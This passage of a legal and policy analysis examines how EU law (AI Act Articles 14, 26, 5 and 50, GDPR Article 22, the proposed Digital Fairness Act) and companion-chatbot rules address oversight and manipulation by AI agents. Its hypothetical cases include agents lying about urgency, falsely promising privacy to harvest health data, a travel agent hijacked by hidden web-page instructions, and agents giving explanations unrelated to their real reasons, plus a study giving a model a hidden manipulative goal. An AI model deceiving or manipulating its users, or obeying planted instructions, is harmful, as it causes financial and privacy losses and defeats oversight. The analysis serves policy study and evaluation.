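It is also uncertain who should pay when a criminal deceives the agent rather than the user. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines authorised push payment fraud as tricking someone into sending money to a fraudster. A user who gave a standing instruction approved only its limits and may never have seen the payment. AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the card issuer as parties that could be held accountable, but leaves the decision to the payment networks.

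AP2's signed mandates are meant to serve as evidence in payment disputes. They could help a user prove that an agent exceeded its limits, but they could also count against a user whose agent made a bad purchase within those limits. UK Finance says that banks refund almost all cases of unauthorised card fraud, but a signed mandate would make it harder for the user to argue that a payment was unauthorised.

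## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European payment rules specify what an approval must contain. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight more broadly, requiring companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit, or if it is a safety part of certain regulated products.

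The Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use those systems in their work. When an employer buys software that screens job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### What the provider must make possible

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, the aim of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

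Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that holds each rejection until someone confirms it. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check of rejected applications.

Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

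- (a) understand its capacities and limits and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected results
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

Under point (b), overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, but the Act doesn't require them to overcome that tendency. It also sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors they should catch.

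The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could exempt many of the authorities most likely to use such systems.

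A second reviewer helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because some wrong matches can fool both reviewers. If each reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 16 (100 × 0.4 × 0.4). But suppose 30 of the wrong matches would look right to anyone. Each reviewer then catches 60 of the other 70, and both miss about 31 (30 + 70 × 1/7 × 1/7). Wolfe and his co-workers tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including pairing two searchers, without success.

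### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, and job applicants must also be told if such a system plays a part in decisions about them.

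Article 26 does not limit how many decisions one person may review. Deployers may organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. But they must follow the instructions for use, so a provider could in effect impose a daily limit by including one there. A provider that sells its product as a way to save time has little commercial reason to do this.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has time to review anything properly or has ever overruled the system.

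### Which agents the rule covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that writes code, shops or manages someone's email isn't normally high-risk, so the Article doesn't cover its approval prompts. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), an AI system that is a safety part of a product such as a lift or a vehicle is high-risk only if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

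Systems with a listed purpose are exempt from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines a system doesn't qualify for this exemption just because a person makes the final decision, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise notes that a recruitment tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Human oversight is therefore one of the conditions for selling a high-risk system and doesn't exempt it from the rules.

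General assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product can be high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. Some popular agents could therefore be subject to Article 14. But the guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

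An employer can also bring an ordinary assistant within the rules by using it to rank job applicants. According to the draft, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk may take on the provider's duties. The employer could then be responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it.

Deployers' duties do not apply to private users. The Act's definition of a deployer, which the German technology association VDE quotes, excludes anyone using an AI system for personal, non-professional activity.

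Article 14 mainly protects the people affected by a decision, such as an applicant who never sees the approval screen. An agent that talks its own user into a poor purchase usually doesn't threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, so Article 14 would give the user little protection even if it applied. The Act's prohibitions in Article 5 and transparency duties in Article 50 address manipulation and hidden identity more directly.

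### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

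Many systems will be exempt for longer. A private employer's hiring system that is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from Articles 14 and 26 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Providers frequently update their agents, so the exemption may not last long, but the regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

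The Omnibus left the wording on competent overseers unchanged, as the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but it weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards, which are meant to turn general requirements into specifications that a provider can follow and an auditor can check. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and on the deployer's duties. The May draft covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves those subjects for later. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14, but national guidance doesn't settle what the rest of the EU will count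 as effective oversight.

### A recruiter with 200 recommendations a day

A hypothetical employer uses an agent that reads job applications, recommends whether to invite or reject each applicant, and gives a short reason. A recruiter has four hours a day to review 200 recommendations, or 72 seconds for each. On a typical day, 10 of the recommendations are wrong. If the recruiter catches half of these errors, 5 get through each day, or about 100 in a month of 20 working days.

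Point (a) concerns understanding and monitoring the agent. The provider supplies a manual that lists the agent's known limits and a screen that shows whether it is running normally. But suppose the agent recommends inviting 16 of 80 applicants over fifty (20 percent) and 36 of 120 younger ones (30 percent). If the two groups are equally qualified, eight of the day's ten errors are rejections of older applicants who should have got an interview. Each rejection looks reasonable on its own, so the recruiter is unlikely to notice the problem. It shows only in the totals, so someone has to have the job of checking them. The gap could easily be chance after one day (p = 0.11), but after a week at the same rates it almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001).

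For point (b), the provider adds a training video on automation bias and a reminder on the screen. The recruiter passes a quiz and is aware of the bias, but there is little reason to expect this alone to change much. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix most silent defects despite a warning about the limits of the tests.

Point (c) requires that the recruiter be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant a score of 82, the manual must make clear whether the score ranks the applicant against others or estimates how well they would do the job. The agent's written reason is harder to interpret. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), agents can state reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions, so the recruiter may understand the explanation and still not know why the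 agent rejected the applicant.

The recruiter may not have enough time to use her power to override under point (d). Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute but overriding one takes six, because the employer requires a written justification. Accepting all 200 takes 200 minutes and each override adds 5, so she has time for 8 overrides in four hours. Even if she noticed all ten errors, she would have to let two through or work late. Requiring a reason for rejections as well would remove the imbalance, but she would then have time to review far fewer applications.

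Point (e) is the easiest to satisfy and to test. When the recruiter presses the stop button at midday, the agent stops and keeps its unsent messages in a queue. But if it has been sending each rejection as she confirmed it, about 74 applicants have already received one. Holding all rejections for two days would let the employer correct a bad batch before anyone received it.

The employer also has its own duty under Article 26. It can document the recruiter's competence, training and authority, since the recruiter is experienced, has done the training and can overrule the agent. "Necessary support" is the vaguest requirement and the most important in this example, because the recruiter mainly lacks time. A regulator could argue that 72 seconds isn't enough for a decision that affects someone's livelihood, but the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough.

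### Whether legal oversight makes systems safer

Before the AI Act became law, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. It also argued that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate by giving the impression that somebody is in control. In the hiring example, the employer can answer a complaint by saying that a qualified recruiter confirmed every rejection. This shifts the blame from the company that built or bought the agent to a recruiter who had 72 seconds per applicant.

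Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and let the public review both.

Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* also starts from the premise that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. The recruiter does the first, because no rejection goes out without her, while an auditor who reviews last month's rejections does the second. An auditor is under less time pressure and can look at patterns, but by the time of the audit, applicants may have taken other jobs. Laux argues that institutions should plan for the failure of individual overseers,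 much as democracies divide power because they don't trust any single official.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias, as point (b) does, rather than regulate the risk directly. Providers must enable this awareness, although deployers control much of the context that causes over-reliance, such as workload. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a training course took place but not whether a recruiter is aware of the bias while working. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and want both providers and deployers to be accountable.

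The best defence of Article 14 relies on its first paragraph, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively. This is a property of the design that a provider can test before selling the product. It could ask 30 recruiters to use the system for a day, include some job applications for which the right decision is known, and count how many of the system's errors they catch. Hossain and colleagues ran a similar test on approval prompts, and the best design more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved. On this view, a provider that skips such a test can't credibly claim to have met the requirement, however complete its manual is.

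This defence answers part of Green's criticism, since it requires the same kind of evidence. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test or set a pass mark, so a provider whose recruiters caught 40 percent of errors could still claim compliance. The provider of a hiring system also checks its own conformity with the Act, without an outside assessor. The test could also overstate how well recruiters catch errors if they know about the planted ones or see more errors than in normal work.

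An employer can use the logs it has to keep to check how well a recruiter catches the system's errors. If about ten recommendations a day are wrong and she overrides only two, she is catching at most a fifth of the errors. This check works only if somebody estimates the error rate without relying on her approvals.

### Overseers who lose their skills

A test before sale also can't show how a year in the job affects overseers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. They build on an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. A recruiter who has spent a year confirming recommendations has assessed few applications from scratch, and new recruiters may never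 learn how.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If they treat users' approvals as a sign of good work, careless approvals could train agents to repeat unnoticed mistakes.

Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence it cites comes from other activities, such as essay writing, and it describes some of that evidence as early. Evidence on the use of agents is mixed. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no detectable effect of experience with agents. Neither study followed the same people for long enough to measure a loss of skill.

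Mitchell and colleagues agree with the critics that the law describes what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can. They would still keep oversight, but they want developers to add pauses at important moments and help users regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want deployers to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and give them work that preserves their skills.

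The employer could apply this by having the recruiter assess ten applications each day before she sees the agent's recommendations. At six minutes each, this would take one of her four hours. She would keep her skills in use and couldn't start from the agent's opinion. The employer would also get about 200 independent judgements a month to compare with the agent's. Some disagreements would be due to her mistakes, so a colleague would have to settle them.

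### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives job applicants some protection. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

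European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that companies cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee confirm each result as a token gesture. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that companies preparing for the AI Act can learn from how the GDPR handles human intervention.

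In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a person who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to the lender, who might be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

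Similarly, if the recruiter accepts 198 of the hiring agent's 200 recommendations after a glance at each, an applicant could claim that the agent in effect made the decision. It is uncertain whether the claim would succeed, because the SCHUFA case concerned a score from a separate company, while here an employee of the employer reviews each recommendation. A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove the claim either, because the agent may be accurate.

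The AI Act regulates how providers and deployers arrange oversight, whereas under the GDPR, weak oversight can make a decision unlawful even if the system is good. The GDPR also gives the applicant a right to invoke. It has applied since 2018, so an employer can't wait until December 2027 to consider whether its recruiter's review is meaningful.

### Oversight in proportion to the risk

Governments and developers are moving away from the idea that a person should approve every action. In its governance framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, or limits the user has set. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive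 sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Under graduated oversight, people can relax their supervision as an agent proves reliable. The evidence of reliability should not come from their own approvals, because a reviewer who isn't paying attention will approve errors and make the agent look better than it is. Even independent checks take a long time to establish high reliability. If 300 randomly chosen recommendations contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks). At 200 recommendations a day, a 1 percent error rate would mean an average of two errors a day.

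Article 14 leaves room for this approach, since oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, and the Act doesn't require a person to review every output. The employer could send the recruiter the 40 most doubtful applications, leaving six minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. But the agent would decide the other 160 alone, rejecting most of them. Unless an exception applied, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably forbid those rejections, because losing the chance of a job is likely to count as a significant effect.

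The employer could let the agent send the invitations without review and have the recruiter check only the rejections. That would leave 148 applications and raise the time for each from 72 to 97 seconds. Spending six minutes on every rejected applicant would take almost 15 hours of recruiters' time a day.

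## Laws against manipulation and hidden identity

Two other parts of the AI Act protect the person using a system. Article 5(1) bans certain manipulative systems, and Article 50(1) gives people a right to know when they are dealing with AI. Both can apply to the ordinary assistants and shopping agents that Article 14 usually doesn't cover.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans, which have applied since February 2025. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding.

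Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have
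- the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting a bias, a psychological weakness or a difficult situation. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal listed only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added the other two. The change matters for agents because they mostly influence people through messages they can see.

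The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. The European Commission points out that a system can learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because they rate it more highly when it does. A model that merely gets a fact wrong usually isn't using a deceptive technique, especially if its provider has warned users about such errors and taken steps to reduce them.

Material distortion means a substantial effect on a decision. By analogy with consumer law, a regulator needn't prove that a particular person changed their mind, only that the technique is likely to have this effect. An experiment could show this. In the e-book study by Salvi and colleagues, people chose promoted books more than twice as often with a persuasive chatbot as with a neutral one, so the persuasion seems to have caused more than half of those choices. But nobody lost more than the value of an e-book, so the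 fourth condition would not be met.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines list factors for judging whether it is significant, including its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability, materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, whatever technique the system uses and even if it doesn't impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines say that unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific situation, but loneliness doesn't because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still violate Article 5(1)(a).

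National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority seems to have announced a fine under either ban so far. Regulators have acted against companion chatbots under other laws. In 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million for violating the GDPR.

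### Three invented agents

Suppose the assistant in a fitness app falsely tells a user that the €120 annual plan will double in price in ten minutes, and he believes it and buys the plan. The assistant has used a deceptive technique and probably distorted his decision, since he would otherwise have had time to compare other plans. But a loss of €120 is unlikely to count as significant harm, particularly if he can get a refund.

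If the same lie worked on 100,000 people, they would spend €12 million in total. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on each person should also be material and significant. So Article 5 probably wouldn't cover the assistant even then. It might cover an assistant that sought out people with heavy debts and talked them into contracts worth thousands of euros.

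The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush consumers into a decision. The directive applies whether or not the harm is significant.

A second agent is a wellness chatbot whose operator wants to collect and sell health data. On the operator's instructions, it sympathises with users, promises that their conversations will stay private, and asks about their illnesses and medication. The promise is a deceptive technique. Article 5 covers any kind of behaviour, so it can apply to a decision to reveal an illness as well as a decision to buy something. The Commission's examples of harmful manipulation include a game that uses a brain-reading headset to make players reveal bank details or intimate information without their knowledge.

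Whether the ban covers the wellness chatbot depends mainly on what happens to the data. If the operator sells the data to employers or insurers, people could lose jobs or insurance, and a regulator can act once such harm is reasonably likely. If the data stays on a secure server, significant harm is much harder to show, although collecting it may still violate the GDPR. A chatbot that was just as sympathetic but honest about the sale would probably fall outside point (a), unless its sympathy amounted to manipulation.

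The third agent books travel. It reads a web page where a fraudster has hidden instructions, then tells its user that every other villa is full and recommends the fraudster's. She approves a €3,000 deposit for a villa that doesn't exist. The loss may well be significant for her, and the agent deceived her though its provider didn't intend it to.

The provider's liability would depend on its precautions. Under the guidelines, providers should take feasible and proportionate measures against harmful manipulation they can reasonably foresee, but they aren't responsible for harm from outside factors they could neither foresee nor control. Planted instructions are a well-known risk, so a provider that ignored them would have a weak defence. A provider that had tested its agent and built in reasonable safeguards could argue that the manipulation was incidental, which is a reason not to apply the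 ban under the guidelines. Article 5 probably doesn't cover the fraudster, who neither supplied the agent nor had authority over its use, but criminal law does.

Article 5 therefore probably does not apply to the first agent, but applies to the second if the harm is serious enough and to the third if its provider was careless.

### The duty to reveal that a system is AI

Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, a date left unchanged by the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide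 turnover.

Unlike Article 5, this duty doesn't depend on harm. It also protects people other than the agent's user, such as a restaurant employee who takes a phone booking from the agent. It adds little for users who installed the agent themselves, because they already know what it is and can't learn from a notice whether its next request is honest.

The European Commission says that labels reduce the risk of deception, but that a labelled chatbot may still violate Article 5's ban on manipulation if it deceives people in other ways and is likely to cause significant harm.

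Experimental estimates differ on how much disclosure changes people's behaviour. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

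In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

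The difference may lie in what people could do with the information. A customer who hears that the caller is a machine can end the call before the sales pitch can work. Survey participants read the message anyway, and its arguments were the same whoever had written them. Cheng and colleagues' work on flattering chatbots fits this explanation, since people trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement of themselves just as much. The technology has also changed since 2019, when customers had more reason to think a machine couldn't help them.

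On this reading, disclosure helps most when an unknown agent makes contact and the person is free to leave. It should help less once someone relies on an agent and wants it to finish a task.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Some governments have written separate rules for chatbots that simulate a relationship. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions rely mainly on notices and safeguards against suicide. China also restricts emotional manipulation. The Chinese column below describes the December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Some details may differ in the final rules.

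| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 (final rules) |
| What the operator must disclose | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human; always to users it knows are minors | That the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction but no more than once a day | That the user is dealing with AI, with further reminders at first use, at login and on signs of dependence |
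| Interruptions | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break | The same notice at least every three hours in a continuing interaction | A reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Main limits | No operation without a protocol on suicide and self-harm; measures to keep sexually explicit images from known minors | No operation without a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts | No emotional manipulation, no inducing unreasonable decisions, no designing for addiction |
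| Who enforces it | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | The internet regulator, its local offices and other agencies |

New York's law would have required a persona such as Big sis Billie to begin with a notice contradicting its claim to be real. The law's repeated reminders, due every three hours, address long sessions and dependence more than persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models changed people's opinions in a single conversation lasting minutes, so an AI system could change someone's mind long before the first reminder appeared.

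Neither state law bans manipulation in general. Both exclude most customer service and productivity tools, so they usually don't cover an agent that manages email or buys groceries, even if it has a name and a friendly manner. An assistant that remembers its user and asks about their feelings is harder to classify.

China's draft goes further than Article 5 in one respect, because its ban on inducing unreasonable decisions doesn't require significant harm. The ban could apply to the fitness assistant if it also offered emotional companionship. But the draft doesn't define an unreasonable decision, which gives officials wide discretion over what a chatbot may say.

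To enforce their state's law, Californians have to notice the violation, show an injury and go to court. New York's attorney general can act without waiting for an injured user to sue. This suits manipulation cases better because victims often don't realise they are being manipulated.

### Deceptive interfaces and the Digital Services Act

The EU has also restricted dark patterns, designs that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. The ban applies even where the harm isn't significant. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three violations of the Act. One was the deceptive design of its blue check mark, which suggested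 a verified identity even though anyone could buy one.

Article 25 has two limits that matter for agents. First, it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant isn't normally part of such a service, and most small companies are exempt. Second, it doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. This excludes most misleading sales tactics and consent screens, which other authorities have to deal with under different rules.

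The AI Act is not limited to platforms. The European Commission counts dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5(1)(a) only if they are likely to cause significant harm. A mild dark pattern in an assistant outside any platform is therefore mainly a matter for consumer law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The rules would then apply 12 months after entering into force, according to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry.

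Article 10 of the proposal would forbid all traders, not just platforms, to use interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act*, by the British technology trade association techUK, calls the definition somewhat vague. A list of practices that are always unfair would make it more specific. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the list includes falsely claiming that a product is running out, shaming people for declining an offer, and adding items to a basket by default. An agent that made such a false claim would break the rule regardless of how little its user lost.

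The proposal may also protect people whom Article 5(1)(b) leaves out. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that if a practice mainly affects particularly vulnerable consumers, and the trader could have foreseen their vulnerability, authorities would judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The vulnerability could come from personal circumstances, which might include loneliness or grief.

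Article 17 concerns products that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Adults could switch off certain features, including those that simulate a personal relationship. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), such features shouldn't be available to minors at all. Some members of the European Parliament find the protection for adults too weak. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. Users attached to a chatbot are also the least likely to switch off the feature that caused the attachment.

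Article 26 deals directly with agents that make contracts for consumers. As William Fry explains, users would have to choose when they first use the agent whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a price limit), or none. They could change this at any time. If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the user had chosen.

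This rule would give providers a reason to avoid commissions, because an agent without them could work with fewer interruptions. William Fry notes that a shop's own assistant might never be allowed to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking, since the shop always has an interest in the sale. The rule may protect individual buyers only modestly. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling shoppers about the promotion made little difference. A confirmation step would give buyers another chance to refuse, but Yan's participants approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they had to review under their own rules.

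The travel agent example shows a gap in the proposal. William Fry points out that Article 10 is about interfaces that deceive consumers and doesn't mention merchants that manipulate an agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. The general rules might apply if the agent's decision counts as the consumer's own. National contract law would determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction, so the outcome could vary between member states.

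### How much harm a ban should require

The main argument for Article 5's high threshold is that persuasion is a normal part of life. Advertisers appeal to emotions, doctors warn their patients and friends give unwelcome advice. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion by asking whether people know about the influence, have accurate information and can still choose freely. These are matters of degree, and a wrong judgement could cost a company 7 percent of its turnover. The Commission says this is why the bans should be read narrowly.

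The threshold also allows some useful systems that influence people covertly. The guidelines mention security training that sends staff fake phishing messages, and a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Both work partly by bypassing people's reasoning, but neither is likely to do significant harm. With a lower threshold, a regulator would have to decide which kinds of hidden influence are good for people.

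Critics can reply that manipulation often takes a little from each of many people. According to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the Commission found manipulative tactics on more than 80 percent of popular shopping websites and apps, and put the cost to consumers at €10.3 billion a year. Spread over the EU's roughly 450 million people, that is about €23 each. Few of these losses would count as significant on their own, though the total is large. Agents could make such losses more common because they can adapt a message to each person at almost no cost.

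Consumer law already covers small losses from purchases without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Fairness Act would strengthen it, but it applies only between traders and consumers. Suppose an employer's scheduling agent gets a worker to accept an extra shift by falsely telling her that all her colleagues have accepted one. She knows it is an AI system, so Article 50 is satisfied. Losing one free evening isn't significant harm under Article 5, and consumer law doesn't apply because she isn't acting as a consumer. None of these EU rules on manipulation would clearly help her, though employment law may in some countries.

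Lowering the threshold only for deception would close part of this gap. Honest advertising and advice would stay lawful because they don't depend on false statements, and regulators wouldn't have to judge how much emotional pressure is too much. But language models also produce false statements by accident. The law would have to distinguish these errors from falsehoods that an agent produces because they get people to agree, which is rarely possible from a single conversation. Regulators would need records of many conversations to see whether the agent's false statements consistently favoured the answer its operator wanted.

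## Developers' tests and limits for manipulation

A developer can test whether its model can manipulate people by giving it a hidden goal and measuring its effect on participants in an experiment. Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, and published the results in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India).

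### Hidden goals in policy, finance and health

Each participant did one of three tasks. In the policy task, they considered a national issue, such as farm subsidies in India. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but carried a higher risk of side effects.

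Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal of winning them over to a particular side and instructions to use manipulative cues. The second group chatted with a version that also had a hidden goal, but it had no instructions to manipulate and was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The third group read information cards, which also favoured one side. Each chat lasted at least five exchanges.

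The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of people
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Afterwards, participants marked their position again and got a chance to act on it. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In the finance task, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra $1 on their strategy. In the health task, they could consult a health adviser and exchange some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

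The study measures efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after a chat than after reading the cards. The researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people who were persuaded by sound arguments. Propensity is the share of the model's responses that contained at least one cue, such as an appeal to guilt, whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

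### Results compared with the information cards

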